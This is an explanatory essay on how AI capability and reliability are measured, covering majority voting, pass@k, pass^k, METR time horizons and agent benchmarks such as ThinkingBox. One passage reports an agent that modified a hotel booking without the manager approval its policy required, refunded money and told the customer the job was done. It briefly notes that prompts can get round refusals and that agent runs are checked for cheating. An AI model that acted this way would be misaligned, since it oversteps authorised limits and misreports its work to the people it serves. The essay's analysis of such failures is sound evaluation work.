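Developers regularly included majority-vote scores in their announcements when they began to release reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with three scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. On average, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample each, 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples and picked the best.

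A separately trained scorer chose the answers behind the 93%, so that score is not a majority vote. OpenAI's announcement used the same score, an average of 13.9 problems solved out of 15 with 1,000 samples, to claim that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States. With one sample, the average was 11.1.

Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared its own model with o1 under two rules. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it human-approved solutions. The AIME 2024 scores from the two developers were:

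| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% |

o1 was 3.4 points ahead of R1-Zero with one attempt and 3.4 points behind with voting. DeepSeek wrote that voting took R1-Zero past o1, which is true under either of o1's scores in the table. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so R1-Zero's 86.7% with voting is 26 problems and o1's 83.3% is 25, a difference of one problem.

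Voting helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. According to OpenAI's appendix, o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt and 78.0% with 64 votes, and on the biology questions voting lowered its score slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. The format may be part of the reason. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers are less likely to match than on a multiple-choice question with only a few options. But the format can't be the whole reason, since o1-preview gained five points from voting on GPQA Diamond.

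### The Grok 3 dispute

A disagreement about counting rules became public in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the model scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, which had come out a week earlier, and labelled the score "cons@64", the consensus of 64 attempts. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reported that xAI compared this score, and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini, with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. The o3-mini score came from single attempts.

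An OpenAI employee objected on X. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini scored 82%, both below o3-mini. xAI had published these scores too, but a reader who compared the tallest bars would have ranked the three models in the reverse of the order that matters to someone who plans to ask each question once.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had charted single-attempt and 64-vote scores together, but Data Phoenix considered the parallel a poor one because OpenAI had given the advantage to the model it wanted to beat. OpenAI's chart showed that o3-mini with one attempt outscored the older o1 with 64 votes, whereas xAI compared its own models' 64-vote scores with a rival's single-attempt scores.

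Data Phoenix is right about the comparison with o3-mini, but 93.3% is still a fair measure of what Grok 3 does with 64 attempts and a majority vote. As others in the argument pointed out, a fair comparison would have given o3-mini 64 votes as well, or at least the same amount of compute.

The dispute also tests the claim that a user could obtain a voted score. A user could do so by asking the question 64 times and counting the answers, or by using a product that does this. xAI's post told readers to press a "Think" button, but did not say that the button would run 64 attempts. With its next major model, the company offered a separate version, Grok 4 Heavy, built on parallel attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same task and then compares their outputs. This isn't a simple vote count, but the resulting score is at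 least for a product that customers can choose.

### What developers report now

Some recent reports give no majority-vote scores. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a developer's report from November 2026, gives pass@32 for two mathematics competitions and pass@8 for a third set of mathematics problems and for programming contests. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it gives both pass@1 (60.4%) and pass@8 (82.9%).

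A supporter of voting would object to this choice for mathematics. The model's score of 96.7% on the 2026 AIME means that at least one of 32 attempts was right on all but one problem, but someone without the answer key could not have picked out the right attempts. The developer has a reasonable defence, since this is a base model intended for further training and its users care about what that training could bring out. One such report is not enough to show that majority voting has gone out of use.

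Developers can still mix scoring rules when they collect rivals' scores. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post about xAI's launch of Grok 4.6 in August 2026, quotes a footnote under which other companies' models get "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". That policy is generous to competitors, who had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks. But it may compare one model's score from a vote with another's from a single attempt.

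### Answers that cannot be counted

A majority vote depends on checking which answers match, so Wang, Wei and colleagues restricted self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They suggested that it might extend to free text if there were a good test of whether two texts agree or contradict each other. Chen, Davis and colleagues also left essays and poems as an open problem.

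A very large number of possible answers can also cause problems for voting. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) puts the chance that 20 voters produce a majority at about 0.001 in medical diagnosis with more than a hundred possible diseases. That calculation assumes that votes spread almost evenly over the diseases and the winner needs an outright majority. A model that knows some medicine will favour a few diagnoses, and the most common answer can win with far less than half of the votes. The problem is worse when the same diagnosis appears under several names, because a simple count splits its votes.

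Majority voting is hard to apply to proofs, even though a proof is either valid or not. Two valid proofs may have nothing in common, and many invalid ones reach the right conclusion, so counting conclusions would not identify a valid proof. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the evaluation project MathArena therefore used a knockout tournament. According to Epoch AI, each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and then judged them in pairs until one was left, which went to human graders. This is a form of best-of-n, because the model's own judgement selects the solution instead of a count.

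Agents pose a further problem, because the result of their work is often a change in the world. An agent that tries 64 times to book a flight on a live system could leave 64 bookings. A developer could run the attempts in copies of the system and compare the final states, but would then need a rule for deciding which differences matter. Voting can still settle a single decision within a task, such as which flight to book, if the options are clear before the agent acts.

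### The cost of more votes

Where voting works, someone still pays for k answers to get one, but the attempts can run at the same time, so the user need not wait k times as long. Wang, Wei and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, which gave most of the improvement in their tests. Bay and Yearick find that the majority answer usually stops changing within a few dozen samples.

Majority voting is less reliable when one wrong answer is nearly as likely as the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 45%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the rest is spread across many other answers, a vote among 64 tries picks the right answer only about 67% of the time. Raising that to 96% takes about 1,000 tries.

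## The case for requiring every attempt to succeed

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over many attempts will almost always be right, but someone who asks once still has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. Under pass^k, a model can do a task only if it succeeds on all k attempts. This is close to how people talk about each other's abilities. A patient wouldn't say that a pharmacist who gets one prescription in ten wrong can fill prescriptions, because the patient needs every one to be right.

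An agent that rarely fails on a single request is also likely to fail at least once over many requests. If it handles each request correctly 95% of the time, it handles 20 in a row correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same arithmetic applies to a single job with 20 steps, if every step has to be right and the agent can't repair its mistakes.

### Customer service in 2024

Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to behave consistently over millions of conversations. In each task of their benchmark, τ-bench, the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and the agent has told the customer everything required. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded on about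 61% of single attempts at the 115 retail tasks and 35% at the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance that eight attempts at the same task all succeed, was about 25%.

That 25% is better read as a rough measure of how many kinds of request a shop could hand over to the agent than as the chance of serving eight customers in a row. If eight customers each bring a randomly chosen retail request, the chance that all eight get the right result is 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Pass^8 is much higher because it repeats the same request, and GPT-4o handled some requests correctly nearly every time. Yao and colleagues kept the average success rate as their main score for comparing agents.

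### Easy questions, sixteen attempts

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but they still sometimes get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer quickly. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

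The prompts come in 136 families of four: an original, called the seed, and three variants. The variants change names, layout or the order of clauses, and are meant to keep the same logic and difficulty. Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. The main score, family pass^4, takes four steps:

1. For each prompt, count the successes c among the six attempts.
2. Estimate the prompt's pass^4 with the standard formula, C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). This is 1 for six successes, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer.
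3. Multiply the results for the four prompts in a family. This estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four at each prompt, all succeed.
4. Average over the 136 families.

A single wrong answer among a family's 24 attempts therefore cuts its score from 1 to 1/3. Family pass@4, by contrast, needs only one success among the 16. A model scores 100% for a family if it answers any one of the four prompts correctly in at least three of the six attempts, because any four attempts at that prompt then include at least one success.

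| Model | pass@1 | pass@4, single prompt | pass^4, single prompt | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the difference between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

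The difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 combines consistent failures on particular prompts with failures that occur only on some attempts. If a model always answers three prompts in a family correctly and always gets the fourth wrong, its family pass@4 is 100% and its family pass^4 is 0%, although its results never vary between attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to this case. On single prompts, its reliability gap, the difference between pass@4 and pass^4, is only 0.4 points, so most of its 7.6-point family gap comes from prompts that it fails consistently. On average across the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to such prompts and half to variation between attempts.

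A supporter of pass^k can reply that the model fails the user either way. Among the top 12 models, failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family, so someone who sees a model answer one version correctly can't safely assume that it will answer the next. But some variants were probably harder than intended. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three prompts had only 11 wrong attempts combined.

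The benchmark also shows an improvement that pass@k would miss. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its family pass@4 stayed at 100%. The extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. Visual perception errors made up about 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

### Business tasks, twenty attempts

Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark applies the same standard to office work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 workflows from retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times, each time in a fresh copy of the company's systems. A program compared the final records with the correct ones, and an attempt failed if the agent had left out a required change or made an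 extra one.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent. It passed 231 tasks on every attempt, more than three times as many as Kimi-K3, and failed 147 on every attempt. Kimi-K3 failed only 31 on every attempt, the fewest of any model.

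The counts in the last column are safer to compare than the pass^20 scores. Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with even one failure in 20. With the plug-in estimate, a task passed 19 times out of 20 adds 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, to the total, so Kimi-K3 has a pass^20 of 17.6% although it passed only 13.4% of the tasks every time. The 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 is exactly its share of tasks passed every time. The plug-in estimate would almost certainly have been higher, so the published scores seem to mix two methods.

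Many of the failures were hard to notice. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed some record and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last reply from the company's software also contained no error message. A customer who believes the job is done won't ask for a second attempt, so a high pass@20 is little help.

In *ThinkingBox*, a post on Microsoft's engineering site, Jaloza (2026) describes one such case. A traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller it was done. After reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

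The same training raised the model's pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8% and the number of tasks it passed every time from 38 to 107. The second increase is a large gain under pass^k, even if the training only made existing abilities more consistent.

### How agents differ from run to run

Pass^k counts complete successes and ignores everything else about an agent's behaviour. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to propose twelve measures in four groups:

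- Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same result, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness covers whether the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

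The study tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

Their outcome consistency measure is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the observed success rate. It is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. In the three-task benchmark from the first section, the tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.64, although the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second practically zero.

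Rabanser and colleagues give credit for consistent failure because people can plan around it. An airline could send the requests that its agent always gets wrong to human staff, but it can't do this if the agent fails on different requests each day. Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, however, because a less accurate agent can be more consistent. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that publishes the scores, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that completes 71.1% has a consistency of only 0.71.

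The agents also varied in how they worked. They mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run (similarity scores of 0.77 to 0.90), but the order of those actions was less consistent (0.58 to 0.78). A changing order makes an agent's work harder to audit, even when the result is correct. The amount of computing they used for the same task also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

The safety measures address another weakness of pass^k, which treats misnaming a folder and deleting it as equal failures. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

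### Choosing k

How fast pass^k falls towards zero depends on the success rate:

| Success rate per attempt | k = 8 | k = 20 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 12% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

An evaluator can make any imperfect system look incapable by choosing a large enough k, so the choice of k needs a reason from outside the metric.

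The standard engineering definition of reliability supports requiring every attempt to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Under that definition, k would be the number of requests in the period. If a shop's agent handles the same kind of refund 20 times a day, pass^20 is the chance of a day without a mistake on those refunds. But Rabanser and colleagues argue that the definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive or how far its conditions may change.

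Taken literally, the standard is also unattainable. Yao and colleagues had millions of conversations in mind, and to have an even chance of a million successes in a row, an agent could fail only about once in 1.4 million attempts, a rate no customer-service team achieves. In practice, people who ask for success "every time" probably want a success rate high enough for the job.

A more modest defence is that a larger k separates models whose averages are close. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points at pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. The gap became about four and a half times as large, but the margins of error also roughly tripled, from 2.6 to 7.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The higher k therefore helped to tell the two models apart, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

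Pass^k matters most directly when one failure ruins the whole job. It is less relevant to work made up of many separate requests, because the expected number of badly served customers depends only on pass@1. If the ThinkingBox tasks were a company's actual requests, GPT-6 Astra would fail about 417 in 1,000 and Kimi-K3 about 426, regardless of their pass^20.

The best reply is again that a company can choose which tasks to automate. With GPT-6 Astra, it could automate the 231 tasks that the model passed every time and leave the rest to staff, while with Kimi-K3 it would have only 68 such tasks. But an agent that succeeds 20 times out of 20 on a task could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, so the company would need many more trials before trusting it with tasks where failure is expensive.

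The argument from long jobs also has a gap, because agents can notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right but catches and fixes most of its errors will finish far more than 36% of 20-step jobs. But the ThinkingBox results suggest that agents are weak at recovering from errors. On average across the models that Li and colleagues analysed, about 80% of failed attempts contained a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. That share may overstate the problem, because their method put an attempt in this category whenever it fitted, even if other categories fitted too.

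### Faulty tasks and graders

If the answer key for a task is wrong, a perfect agent fails every time, which can greatly lower both pass@1 and pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. If a correct agent could never pass those 24, it could score at most 52% on the full set under any of the counting rules. Accuracy clearly improved on the reduced set, but consistency did not reliably improve, as expected, because the consistency measure also rewards consistent failure.

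*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages on corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, removes the effect of impossible tasks by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. An impossible task adds nothing to either score, so removing it from the benchmark raises both by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio measures how consistent the agent is on the tasks it can sometimes do. It has to be reported with pass@1, because an agent that always passes one task and never passes any other gets a perfect ratio.

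Occasional grading errors are harder to correct, and pass^k magnifies them. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts at random, a perfect agent scores 98% on pass@1, 85% on pass^8 and 67% on pass^20. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

Kelly and colleagues used one language model to grade answers and another to audit the failures. The second model flagged 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly defensible, which is about 0.3% of all attempts. This is a small error at pass@1, but if these cases were spread evenly over the attempts, about 5% of groups of 16 would contain at least one, which is enough to fail the group when every attempt must succeed.

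Refusals have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. That is reasonable for measuring what users get, but a refusal is weaker evidence that the model can't count mugs.

In ThinkingBox, the simulated customer can cause errors too. Two language models checked 19,390 of its messages and labelled 6.3% as containing contradictions or important unsupported claims. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these labels. The labelled share was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4, which may explain a small part of the large difference between their pass^20 scores. Li and colleagues also count software and connection errors as failed attempts. A single dropped connection, or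 one order number invented by the simulated customer, can therefore prevent a good agent from succeeding in all 20 attempts at a task.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

The scores on *Humanity's First Exam* do not show how often models fail at everyday questions, because the benchmark excludes questions that every tested model answered correctly every time. These may be the great majority of easy questions. The benchmark kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and it applied the same kind of test, with two more models, to the variants.

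Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that 16 of the 18 models they evaluated came out after they had finished collecting the prompts, and that these models did about equally well on seeds and variants. The first point shows that the prompts still produce failures in newer models. The second doesn't help much, because both seeds and variants had been selected for failure.

The human results raise a further difficulty. People working without calculators or other tools correctly answered 90.8% of the final seeds, below the pass@1 of every model in the top 12. Even this figure slightly overstates human accuracy, because the benchmark kept only seeds that at least three of four people had solved. Nobody measured whether the same person could answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each. If each human attempt had an independent 90.8% chance of success, the chance of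 succeeding on all 16 would be about 21%. Real people would probably do better, because their errors would cluster on certain questions, but they might well do worse than the best models.

Kelly and colleagues answer that the gap between the family scores hardly changes, at 7.0 to 80.6 points, if they keep only the 86 families whose seed all four people solved. This is good evidence that the questions are easy for people, but it doesn't show whether people would succeed 16 times out of 16. Without that comparison, a family pass^4 below 100% is weak evidence that a model is less reliable than people.

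### Work that does not need the same result every time

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is always right, but reply that current agents are far from that point and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are one such pair.

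The other objection is that consistency is sometimes undesirable. A tool for brainstorming should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may find one that a more rigid agent would miss. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users omit or reweight any of their measures that conflict with the system's purpose.

They also distinguish between agents that assist people and agents that act alone. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can throw away the bad ones, and such assistants became popular while they were still quite unreliable. When an AI customer-service agent issues a refund, it takes effect without anyone checking it. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable without supervision.

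## The case for a stated success rate

Supporters of a fourth view say that "can the model do this?" has no single yes-or-no answer, because different jobs need different success rates. They would state how often the model succeeds and under what conditions, and let readers judge whether that is enough for their purpose.

Ability comes in degrees in ordinary life too. A basketball player who makes 90% of free throws is better at them than one who makes 60%. If k is large, both players score nearly 100% under pass@k and nearly zero under pass^k. The two percentages describe the difference without anyone having to choose a k.

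### Ability as a proportion of successes

An old philosophical theory, the conditional analysis, says that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) describes a problem for it. A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She presumably had the ability to make it, but the theory implies that she didn't, because she tried and failed.

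The philosopher Jaster's "success view" replaces the single trial with a proportion. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a "sufficiently high" share of all the relevant situations where she means to do the thing. A golfer who would sink a putt 95 times in 100 still has the ability when she misses, and making the putt once doesn't give the ability to someone who would sink it only 2 times in 100.

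This definition leaves open how high a proportion is sufficient and which situations are relevant. The choice of situations can matter as much as the required proportion. The encyclopedia gives the example of a tennis player who can serve only on a well-kept court, with little wind and no distractions. Her success rate is high if all the relevant situations are like that, but much lower if they include windy days on bad courts.

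### When a model "tries"

Jaster's definition refers to what the agent intends, which is awkward for a language model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a version that doesn't depend on whether models have intentions. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". It counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task.

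They propose a behavioural test for trying, with two parts:

- The output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task.
- The output stays the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't matter.

Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model might also give the correct answer without adding. If it had been told to answer "57" to everything, it would fail the first test, and if it had been told to pick a random number between 50 and 60, it would fail the second.

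An evaluator who follows this account discards the outputs that fail the test and calculates the success rate from the rest. This excludes refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures in their benchmark of easy questions. A model could then score 80% while completing only 4% of the requests it receives, because it attempts only 5% of them. Harding and Sharadin accept that how often a model tries is also worth reporting. They warn that if it tries on only a narrow range of questions, the evidence for a general capability is weak.

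The test needs adjustment for models whose answers vary. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will often change its answer after a harmless rewording, just as it often would if asked the same question again. An evaluator would have to make many attempts with each wording and compare how often each answer appears.

Models that never try pose a harder problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model less likely to try and leaves its ability intact, since the right prompt can often get round the refusal. But if no prompt could make the model produce hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest considering only actions that the model has a real probability of taking.

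They require reliability partly because a program that outputs random tokens could produce any correct answer by luck. How much reliability they require depends on the capability. For a harmful capability such as producing hate speech, they note that people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation. This allows the argument for pass@k in safety testing without extending it to customer service.

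### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure with a stated success rate is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually takes much less time.

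METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. (METR uses the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of a few very slow attempts.) Some tasks have only an estimated time.
2. Run the AI agent six times on each task, and check the runs for cheating.
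3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, it can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

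OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is an old model by now but a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that b is about 0.81, which is enough to calculate the rest of the curve:

| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12 hours 30 minutes |
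| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | under 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last row helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR would need many more tasks to measure one, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect agent would fail them.

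Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, but doesn't say how often the models finish such tasks. METR's headline measure uses 50%, so "can finish" probably means "finishes about half the time". Supporters of this view want that kind of detail stated.

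The latest horizons are also much less certain than the earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model succeeded on most of METR's tasks, and few were long enough to show where it started to fail. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the figures for how long they take humans are estimates.

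*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times, which METR treats as exact. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

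Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the shape of METR's curve, which assumes that multiplying the time a task takes a human by ten always adds the same difficulty for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In the flat region, a slight improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon a lot, so GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which falls in that region, deserves some caution.

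### Cover@τ and G-Pass@k

A time horizon averages over many tasks of similar length, so a 50% success rate could mean that the model completes each task half the time, or that it always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. METR says the actual pattern is between these two. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

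Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves on at least a fraction τ (the Greek letter tau) of attempts, separates these cases. On METR's 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, GPT-5's Cover@1, which requires success every time, is about one third. At the lowest useful setting, which requires one success in six runs, its score is about two thirds.

The ThinkingBox results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 give two points on the same kind of curve:

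| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover@0.05 (at least 1 success in 20) | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Cover@1 (20 successes in 20) | 45.6% | 13.4% |

Kimi-K3 is ahead at low values of τ and GPT-6 Astra at high ones, so their curves must cross in between. A buyer who knows the success rate a job requires can see which model is better for it.

Cover@τ depends on each task's true success rate, which evaluators can only estimate. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.8 and a task's true rate is 0.75. With 5 attempts, the task will wrongly appear to meet the threshold 63% of the time. With 20 attempts that falls to 41%, and with 100 it is still about 15%.

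G-Pass@k includes this chance variation in the score. It is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. If τ is 0.75 and k is 8, at least six of the eight attempts must succeed. In the three-task benchmark from the first section, with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this happens 96%, 14% and practically 0% of the time. The average, about 37%, is the G-Pass@8 score. Cover@0.75 would be 33%, since only one of the three tasks has a true success rate above 0.75.

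The estimator extends the ones for pass@k and pass^k. From n recorded attempts with c successes, it calculates the share of all groups of k attempts that contain enough successes:

G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from τk (rounded up) to k

For example, 10 attempts with 7 successes contain 210 groups of four. Of these, 105 have exactly three successes and 35 have four, so the estimate for τ = 0.75 is 140/210, or 67%.

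G-Pass@k equals pass@k when τ is so low that one success is enough, and it equals pass^k when τ is 1. When τ is just above one half, more than half the attempts must be correct, which is stricter than a majority vote if the wrong answers differ from one another. As k grows, G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ, unless some task's success rate is exactly τ.

### Choosing the threshold

These measures replace the choice of k with a choice of τ, which may look like little progress. If τ is 0.8, a task with a success rate of 81% counts and one with 79% doesn't, although no user would notice the difference. Jaster's "sufficiently high" doesn't specify a number. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) don't specify one either in their machine learning definition, which counts a capability as present if average performance stays significantly above a baseline τ even when the wording changes slightly.

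For a particular job, however, the threshold can be calculated from the time a success saves and a failure loses, so it need not be arbitrary. Suppose an agent saves a worker 30 minutes when it succeeds. If a failure loses 5 minutes because the worker spots it at once, using the agent saves time at any success rate above about 14%. If a failure takes an hour to fix, the agent has to succeed more than 67% of the time. If it takes an eight-hour day, the figure is 94%. A threshold calculated this way is specific to the job, so a benchmark that serves many users can't use it as a single standard.

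A 50% success rate is far too low for many jobs. METR's choice of 50% makes more sense for comparing models than for deciding whether to rely on one. METR found very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and it expects the same at higher rates. But GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, so someone who needs 80% reliability and reads only the headline figure will greatly overestimate the length of tasks it can handle reliably enough.

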